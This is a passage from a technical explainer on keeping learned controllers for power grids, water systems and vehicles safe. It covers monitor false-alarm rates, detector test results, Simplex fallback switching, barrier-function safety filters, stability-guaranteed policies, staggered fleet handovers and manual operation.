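Manoharan's remedy is a random audit. For each new state of the grid, the program fully simulates a random sample of line outages and uses the results to decide which others it can skip. If the approximation is bad, the audit reveals this and the program simulates more cases. The overload rate stayed within the 15% limit on all three grids, with 29–75% fewer full simulations than simulating every outage. The guarantee applies to each grid state separately rather than to a yearly average, so low overload rates in some hours can't offset high rates in others. It still allows some skipped cases to cause overloads, and the test used an optimiser rather than a learned controller to change the grid's state.

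### False alarms when danger is rare

A monitor that seems accurate can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous conditions are rare. If b is the share of hours that are dangerous, d the share of those that trigger an alarm, and f the share of safe hours that do:

share of alarms that are real = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

In *OGAM* (2026), a monitor for robot policies caught 87–100% of failed runs and wrongly stopped 3–5% of successful ones. The next table assumes similar rates for a pump monitor, which catches 90% of dangerous hours and gives a false alarm in 4% of safe ones.

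| Dangerous hours | Real alarms per year | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 788 | 315 | 29% |
| 1 in 100 | 79 | 347 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 350 | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 350 | 99.8% |

A utility with 1,000 such pumps would get about 40 false alarms an hour, which could create the kind of backlog that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco. If one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm still raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 2.2%, which may justify a simple automatic check but not a shutdown. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 4% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real.

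Even a false-trip rate of 0.1% is too high for equipment that decides many times a second. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tests learned detectors of grid faults with a limit of one false trip per 1,000 decisions and a decision every 2.5 milliseconds. At that rate, a relay would make a false trip decision every 2.5 seconds on average. The real rate on a quiet grid could be much lower, since the tests used simulated disturbances, but meeting the limit doesn't by itself show that a detector is ready for use.

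Designers can require the score to stay high for some time before the alarm sounds, as *OGAM* does for three seconds. This removes brief false alarms but also delays real ones. For driving software, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the average time to a false alarm and the worst-case average delay in detecting a change. The acceptable delay is much shorter for a car than for a tank monitor, which can wait ten minutes for certainty.

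### What recent tests found

Researchers often evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses AUROC to compare eight detectors on a learned policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each of six faults. Each run continued for 334 steps after the fault began, and a detector that never raised an alarm is counted as taking 334 steps to detect the fault.

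| Fault | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of abnormal steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| All movements rescaled | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Changed response to one command | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Noisy readings are easy to spot, but the last two faults change only the relationship between readings and commands, so each reading looks normal on its own. The long detection delays arose because the detector that performed best on four of these faults, a learned model of how the craft should respond, sounded an alarm only when its score exceeded the highest one seen in normal flight. Lowering that threshold would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. Disagreement within an ensemble performed moderately well, with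 an average AUROC of 0.72 across nine faults. A lander is a simple system, so the ranking of detectors may not carry over to a grid, but a valve that responds late would be hard to detect for the same reason as the last two faults.

On real driving data, the unfamiliarity of a scene barely predicted failure. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors on a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images. A plan counted as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average from the human driver's path, or would have hit another road user that the driver avoided. Two measures of how unusual the scene was to the network scored 0.500 and 0.526 at predicting failure. A monitor trained on past failures, using only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path, scored 0.900. Rejecting the fifth of plans it rated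 riskiest would reduce the failure rate among the rest from 31% to 17%.

Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. For a second network, which maps nearby lanes, it scored up to 0.729, compared with 0.825 for a monitor trained on the network's outputs. The planner never drove the car, and departing from a human's path isn't necessarily dangerous. A monitor that learns from failures also needs examples of them, and a utility with a new controller may have none.

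In *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026) built a learned simulator that screens proposed changes to aeration and chemical dosing in wastewater treatment. They found that rejecting proposals far from past operation blocked some good ones and missed some unsafe ones that closely resembled past operation. They added a check that simulates a proposal again, dividing the simulated period at events such as a change in aeration, and withdraws approval if the results conflict. The simulator had wrongly approved 187 proposals as safe from high emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The check stopped about half of them (93), while dividing the period by repeated halving stopped only 20.

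### Monitors that share the controller's blind spots

Engineers usually train a monitor on the same data as the controller, so the monitor can inherit the data's faults. If a flow meter read 5% low throughout the training period, both programs will treat the low reading as normal. If a simulator left out sticking valves, a monitor trained on its simulations to predict failures will have no examples of the failures that sticking valves cause.

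*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) also points out that a monitor fitted to all of a network's training examples learns to accept any that the network gets wrong. One image classifier misjudged 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting one type of monitor raised the share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, a small but consistent gain.

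They also asked how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. In more than half of their tests with images from unknown categories, it would have missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of images from known categories, it would have missed more of the errors and rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

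A perfect detector may be impossible to build. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm that has only normal data can approach the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that it can't if normal and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. For example, a demand of 450 megawatts could come from an ordinary hot day or from a new kind of load, and more records of ordinary days wouldn't help a detector tell which. When the two groups don't overlap, such learning is possible for detectors built from standard fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

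Digital sensors have finitely many readings, but 100 sensors with 1,000 levels each have 10³⁰⁰ combinations, so that condition is little help in practice. A more useful condition is that unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can then be learned, though without a limit on the range of normal inputs nobody can say in advance how much data it will take. A broken sensor that reads nine metres in a five-metre tank fits this condition, but a summer slightly hotter than any on record does not. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose detectors for particular situations and not expect one that works everywhere.

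As with redundant controllers, the practical solution is to give the monitor information the controller lacks, such as a separate sensor's readings or a physical equation. This matters most in a fleet where every unit runs the same monitor.

### Watching the whole fleet

Some shared errors are visible only when all the units are viewed together. It is normal for one battery to charge at 60% power, but clearly odd for 1,000 batteries to do so during a power shortage. A fleet monitor can therefore track total output and count how many units act unusually in the same few minutes.

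Suppose each of 1,000 batteries acts unusually 1% of the time. On average, ten do so at once. If the batteries are independent, the standard deviation is about three, and a count of 30 would be extremely rare. But if the correlation between batteries is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about ten, and counts of 30 will occur fairly often. The threshold should come from the fleet's own history, including days of bad weather, rather than from a calculation that assumes independence.

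Another approach is to compare each unit with others in similar conditions. Factories do this with control charts, which flag items that fall outside normal variation. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026) used one on test records of Ford car transmissions. In one data set, it flagged 0.56% of the transmissions, including all three with confirmed faults. This works well for finding a single bad unit, but if every pump doses too little chlorine, the average drops too and no pump stands out.

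Comparing software versions avoids this problem. If 500 inverters run the new version and 500 nearby ones still run the old one, both groups are exposed to the same weather. Forty sudden pauses in the first group and two in the second would point strongly to the update. The comparison needs a log of each unit's version and the accurate time of every fault, and the log should also list what the units depend on. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a log of 96 robots in which computer and network faults affected 18 robots and hardware faults affected six. These totals don't show how many robots failed at once.

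The log can also trigger a pause in an update. Suppose a battery normally fails once in 1,000 days, and 50 batteries have had the new version for two weeks. The expected number of failures is 0.7, and four or more would occur by chance about once in 170 such trials. Two failures within the same five-minute interval are much stronger evidence of a common cause, because independent failures would coincide only about once in 17,000 trials. A rule based only on the number of failures would not pause the update for those two.

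### A shared fault or a correct response

Units also act together when they are working properly. If a power station trips, every battery should discharge at once, and a fleet monitor will record a thousand unusual actions in the same second. The monitor can't distinguish this correct response from a mass error by timing alone.

The best evidence of whether the units are responding correctly is a measurement they don't supply. During the Blue Cut fire, an independent frequency meter would have contradicted the inverters' false readings. If batteries discharge and an independent meter confirms a fall in frequency, the response is probably right. Comparing units that run different software provides weaker evidence. If only one version reacts, that version is suspect, but if all of them react, they may still rely on the same bad forecast, or their developers may have misread a standard in the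 same way. Engineers can also replay the recorded inputs through a simple hand-written controller, but usually too late to help during the event.

Mistaken interventions vary widely in how much harm they do. Pausing an update for a day by mistake usually does little harm, so the rule that triggers a pause can be sensitive. Stopping 1,000 two-megawatt batteries by mistake during a real power shortage removes up to 2,000 megawatts of supply. A central monitor with the power to do that becomes a common cause of failure itself, so it should require independent evidence before it acts.

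## Fallback controllers and enforced limits

When a monitor raises an alarm, engineers can hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller, or let the learned controller continue and correct any command that would break a limit. They can also design the policy so that it can't destabilise the network. These methods can contain a confidently wrong action because they don't use the learned controller's confidence score.

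### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. The program runs a fast, unproven routine, checks that the result is sorted, and uses a slow, proven routine if the check fails or the fast one takes too long.

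There is often no quick way to tell whether a pump speed is the right one, so the Simplex switch applies a weaker test. It allows any command that leaves the system in a state from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit. The recoverable set contains the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system within those limits from then on.

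Suppose a tank with a floor area of 500 square metres must never fall below 1 metre, and customers use up to 600 cubic metres an hour. The trusted controller turns on all the pumps, which together supply 700 cubic metres an hour, but only after half an hour of start-up. The level could fall 60 centimetres in that time, so with the pumps off, the recoverable set is every level from 1.6 metres up. The level is now 1.8 metres, and the learned controller makes a decision every 15 minutes.

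1. The learned controller proposes to leave the pumps off until its next decision.
2. The switch calculates that the level could fall by 30 centimetres, to 1.5 metres.
3. That level is admissible but not recoverable, so the switch hands control to the trusted controller immediately.
4. The level falls to 1.2 metres at worst while the pumps start, then rises.

If the switch had waited for the next decision, the tank could have fallen to 0.9 metres. A rule that triggers only when a tank is nearly at its limit can act too late. This may be one reason hand-written rules only partly corrected the learned pump scheduler for D-Town.

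*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) lists three ways to decide when to switch to the trusted controller. The simplest is to add a margin for the fastest possible change between decisions. In the example, the trusted controller would take over below 1.9 metres, whatever the learned controller proposed. The other two methods simulate the proposed action or calculate every state it could lead to. They could leave the learned controller in charge at 1.8 metres if it proposed starting the pumps, which would be halfway through start-up at the next decision.

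The recoverable set is much harder to calculate when there are dozens of variables. If engineers underestimate its size, the switch keeps interrupting a good controller, and if they overestimate it, the switch acts too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this calculation limits how good the switching rule can be, and considers several fallback controllers instead of one. One controller may be able to recover from a state that another can't. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

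The trusted controller doesn't have to perform well in ordinary conditions. A fallback that wastes electricity is still useful if it keeps water in the tank. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one that uses the older 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, reliability depends more on having a simple, reliable core than on the amount of diversity.

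The switch and the trusted controller also have to keep running when the complex software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle, and that an operating-system fault can crash them. Sha's group proposed putting the trusted parts directly on a programmable chip, where such a fault can't affect them.

A sudden switch from the learned controller to the fallback can disturb the equipment. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' outputs to smooth the change. Blending suits pump speeds better than steering commands.

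### A safety filter for a water tank

A safety filter changes a command only as much as necessary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a widely used form of it. Engineers define a safety margin h, called a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter then requires:

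dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

Suppose the same tank supplies a neighbouring zone through a valve, and a learned controller sets the outflow. The margin h is the water level minus the 1-metre minimum. The level changes at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / 500 metres an hour, so the condition becomes:

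outflow ≤ inflow + 500 × α × h

With an inflow of 450 cubic metres an hour and α at 0.2 per hour, the limit is 450 + 100h. The learned controller requests 600 throughout.

| Water level | Margin h | Highest permitted outflow (m³ per hour) | Outflow after the filter (m³ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 650 | 600 |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 600 | 600 |
| 1.6 m | 0.6 m | 510 | 510 |
| 1.1 m | 0.1 m | 460 | 460 |
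| 1.0 m | 0 | 450 | 450 |

At 1.6 metres, the filter reduces a requested outflow of 600 to 510, the nearest permitted value. With several valves or pumps, it finds the nearest permitted combination by minimising the squared difference from the request, which a computer can do in milliseconds. If the outflow stays at its limit, the margin shrinks as h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting margin. It falls from 60 centimetres to 22 after five hours and 8 after ten, but never reaches zero.

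A larger α makes the filter act later. With α at 1 per hour, it wouldn't reduce the request for 600 until the level reached 1.3 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes an industrial filter with one such setting. The time between decisions limits how large α can be. If the valve holds each setting for an hour and α is 2 per hour, a margin of 10 centimetres becomes a shortfall of 10 centimetres before the next decision.

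The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. Suppose the inflow meter reads 495 cubic metres an hour when the true inflow is 450. With α back at 0.2, a tank starting at 1.6 metres would fall below its minimum after about four hours and settle at 0.55 metres. If the level sensor reads half a metre too high, the filter allows the true level to fall to 0.5 metres. Engineers can allow for a known maximum error, for example by subtracting 45 cubic metres an hour from the permitted outflow. Wabersich and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that disturbances stay within known bounds.

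The equipment must also be able to carry out the correction. If the neighbouring zone needs at least 480 cubic metres an hour, no outflow satisfies both requirements once the level is below 1.3 metres. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for ruling out such conflicts in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the simple condition also requires a command that acts directly on the margin's rate of change. A tank's valve does this, but a car's brake changes its speed first and its distance from an obstacle only afterwards, so braking needs a more complicated condition.

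*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) tested filters on conventional controllers in simulated grids. When demand rose on a four-generator grid, the filter prevented a voltage violation and kept every monitored voltage and frequency within limits. After the loss of a generator, it reduced the frequency violation but couldn't prevent it, because the remaining generators had too little room to respond. On the New England grid, the filter cut the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 in one test and prevented a voltage collapse in a harsher test. The filter is useful even when the guarantee doesn't apply, but operators can't then rely on it to keep the grid within limits.

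### Controllers whose form guarantees stability

Engineers can also restrict what a policy can learn. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, did this for inverters that respond in the first seconds after a disturbance. Each inverter measures the frequency at its own location and absorbs or supplies power. The policy must do nothing when the frequency is normal, and it must be monotone, meaning that it never absorbs less power at a higher frequency than at a lower one.

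Cui and colleagues built this rule into the network. Its ReLU units switch on one after another as the frequency moves further from normal, and each one changes the slope of the response. Training adjusts the slopes but can't make any of them negative.

The proof tracks the energy of the disturbance, which combines the generators' departures from their normal speed with the strain on the lines between them. If the grid settles at its normal frequency, the main part of the calculation is:

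rate of change of energy = −(sum of Dᵢxᵢ²) − (sum of xᵢuᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the frequency deviation at location i, uᵢ is the power that the inverter there absorbs, and Dᵢ is the natural damping, which is positive. An inverter that absorbs 2 megawatts when the frequency is 0.1 hertz high contributes −0.2 to the total, and one that supplies 3 megawatts when the frequency is 0.2 hertz low contributes −0.6. A monotone policy through zero never makes a positive contribution, so the energy falls until the grid settles.

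This argument doesn't involve probabilities, so it holds even if the inverters' errors are not independent. If 1,000 copies share a badly chosen slope, they may respond wastefully or too weakly, but each still removes energy from the disturbance or leaves it unchanged. The condition also holds if some units are lost, because the remaining contributions are still zero or negative.

In simulations of the New England grid, the learned controllers scored about 11% lower on average than the best linear response on a combined measure of frequency deviation and control effort, where lower is better. The linear response is also monotone, so learning improved performance but did not strengthen the stability guarantee. A network trained without the monotonicity restriction also scored well in training but caused large oscillations in the test, so ordinary training results would not have shown that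 it was unstable.

The proof assumes lines without energy losses, steady voltages, an immediate response to the true frequency, and no line close to its stability limit. The simulations used a more detailed model of the generators and frequency measurement. They tested load changes and random starting conditions, but not short circuits. A false frequency reading like those during the Blue Cut fire would still produce the wrong response.

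Delay also matters, as the earlier example of 12,000 overcorrecting inverters showed. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (Yuan, Feng et al., 2025) includes this effect in its proof for voltage control. Each device moves only part of the way to its new setting at each step, and the permitted move gets smaller as the devices' responses get steeper.

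Yuan and colleagues also relax the condition on each unit. Some devices may respond in the wrong direction if others compensate, which allows better control when devices can share measurements. However, the proof no longer holds if a compensating device disconnects. Errors from noise and communication delays have a limited effect that grows with their size. The theory uses simplified power-flow equations, but the tests used the full equations on a model of a university microgrid with 13 controlled solar plants.

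The controllers above stop a disturbance but don't necessarily return the frequency to normal. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) adds a monotone network to a controller that restores it at the lowest generating cost. In one simulated disturbance of the New England grid, the combined controller took 4.4 seconds to settle, compared with 7.1 for a version without learning, and the largest frequency deviation was about 6% smaller. The proof of its guarantees again relies on a simplified grid model.

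A stable grid can still break a safety limit before it settles. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains wind-turbine controllers to imitate an optimiser that keeps the frequency above 59.5 hertz. In a detailed simulation of a small grid, a sudden shortage of 0.75 megawatts lowered the frequency to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and about 59.5 with it. In tests on a simpler model, small imitation errors took the frequency slightly below the limit. The stability proof covers the simpler model, and keeping the frequency above the limit depends on how well the controllers imitate the optimiser.

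Han, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis*, use neural networks to learn stability conditions that can be checked separately for each group of components. These conditions are less restrictive than those derived by hand, but an error in a learned condition could let the same unsafe design pass at every site.

### When the fallback fails

A false reading can make the learned controller, the switch and the trusted controller fail together. If a level sensor sticks at 3 metres while the tank empties, the switch still classifies the tank as recoverable, and the trusted controller would also leave the pumps off. The fallback therefore needs its own sensor, as any second channel does.

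A trusted controller can also go out of date. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical failures can change a system so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. The trusted controller in the tank example relies on pumps that supply 700 cubic metres an hour. If wear reduces this to 550, the water level falls even at full pumping whenever customers use 600, and no level is recoverable while demand stays that high. The wear can go unnoticed for years if the learned controller rarely runs the pumps at full output. Engineers should therefore test the fallback regularly on the real equipment and recalculate the recoverable set after any major change.

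Stopping isn't always safe either. A driver at 100 kilometres an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 97 metres to stop, compared with about 35 metres at 50 kilometres an hour. On a fast road, drivers may therefore see a robotaxi stopped just beyond a bend too late to avoid it. Even on a slow street, a stopped vehicle can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco. A stop is safe only where other drivers can see the vehicle in time and emergency vehicles can get past. Elsewhere, the fallback must be able to drive to such a place, which requires working sensors, steering and power. On an elevated road with no shoulder, like some in Wuhan, the nearest safe place may be the next exit.

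### Thousands of units switching together

A handover that is harmless at one site can disturb a whole grid if every unit makes it at once. The size of the step is:

power step = number of units × change in power per unit

Suppose 1,000 batteries are each supplying 1.5 megawatts when a bad update triggers their monitors, and the fallback rule cuts each to 0.3 megawatts. The grid loses 1,200 megawatts at once. In a 50-hertz grid with 30,000 megawatts of spinning capacity and an inertia constant H of 4 seconds, the frequency starts to fall by 0.25 hertz per second. Under the single-element rule, the operator should count this handover as one loss when deciding how much reserve to hold.

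Staggering the handover gives other generators time to respond. The table assumes that they can raise their output by 100 megawatts a minute.

| Time over which the batteries switch | Fall in battery output | Largest shortfall left for the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1,200 MW immediately | 1,200 MW |
| 3 minutes | 400 MW a minute | 900 MW |
| 6 minutes | 200 MW a minute | 600 MW |
| 12 minutes | 100 MW a minute | None |

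A random delay of up to 12 minutes in each battery would spread the handover without any communication. To avoid staying under a suspect controller during the delay, each battery could freeze its output at the alarm and move to the fallback setting when its delay ends. The last battery would then supply another 0.3 megawatt-hours before switching, so it must have that much charge left. Tanks need a similar allowance. The tank in the Simplex example could lose 24 centimetres in 12 minutes, so its switch would have to act at a level 24 centimetres higher.

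Freezing is the wrong response if the batteries are already making a shortage worse. If all 1,000 are charging at 1.5 megawatts each when the grid is 500 megawatts short, they should stop charging quickly. But switching them all to supply 0.3 megawatts each would cause a step of 1,800 megawatts and turn the shortage into a surplus of 1,300 megawatts. A better fallback would adjust each battery's output in proportion to how far the measured frequency is from normal, and stop when the frequency recovered. The batteries should also return to the learned controller at staggered times, since switching back together can produce the same step in the opposite direction.

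### Manual operation

Operators often name manual control as the last fallback, but it works only if enough people are available, have enough time and still know how to run the equipment. In the Simplex example, a person who finds the tank at 1.8 metres with the pumps off has ten minutes to start them. When all six zones in the earlier example shared a low forecast, staff had 30 hours to respond. When grid frequency is falling by 0.25 hertz per second, people can't react fast enough, so automatic controls have to stop the fall before staff can decide what to do.

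The time people need to take back control varies widely. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to do so when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 700 metres in 25.7 seconds. A system designed around the average driver would therefore give many slower drivers too little time.

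Staffing is a problem when many sites hand control to operators at once, as it was for San Francisco's stranded robotaxis. If 40 pump stations each need ten minutes of attention an hour, the utility needs seven people. A night shift of two can look after only 12 stations, and the other 28 have to run safely unattended. Each station therefore needs an automatic fallback, even where people are the final safeguard.

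Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation removes the routine work through which operators keep their skills, then leaves them to handle the most difficult situations. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 is an example. When ice blocked the aircraft's speed probes, the automation correctly signalled a problem and the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots then put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

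Manual operation can succeed when staff know the equipment and can reach it. In December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors to cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and restored power within hours by operating the breakers by hand. This was an attack rather than a controller's error, but the recovery depended on manual equipment and people who could use it, and a utility that removes either to save money loses this fallback.

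Staff can regularly practice running a plant by hand and still keep most of the savings from a learned controller. Drayton Valley's water plant used 13% less chemical with its learned controller. If staff ran such a plant by hand one day in 30, with no saving on that day, the average saving would still be about 12.6%. Practice on quiet days doesn't prepare staff for a storm in which every site hands over to them, so they also need simulator exercises in which many controllers fail at once and some readings are false.
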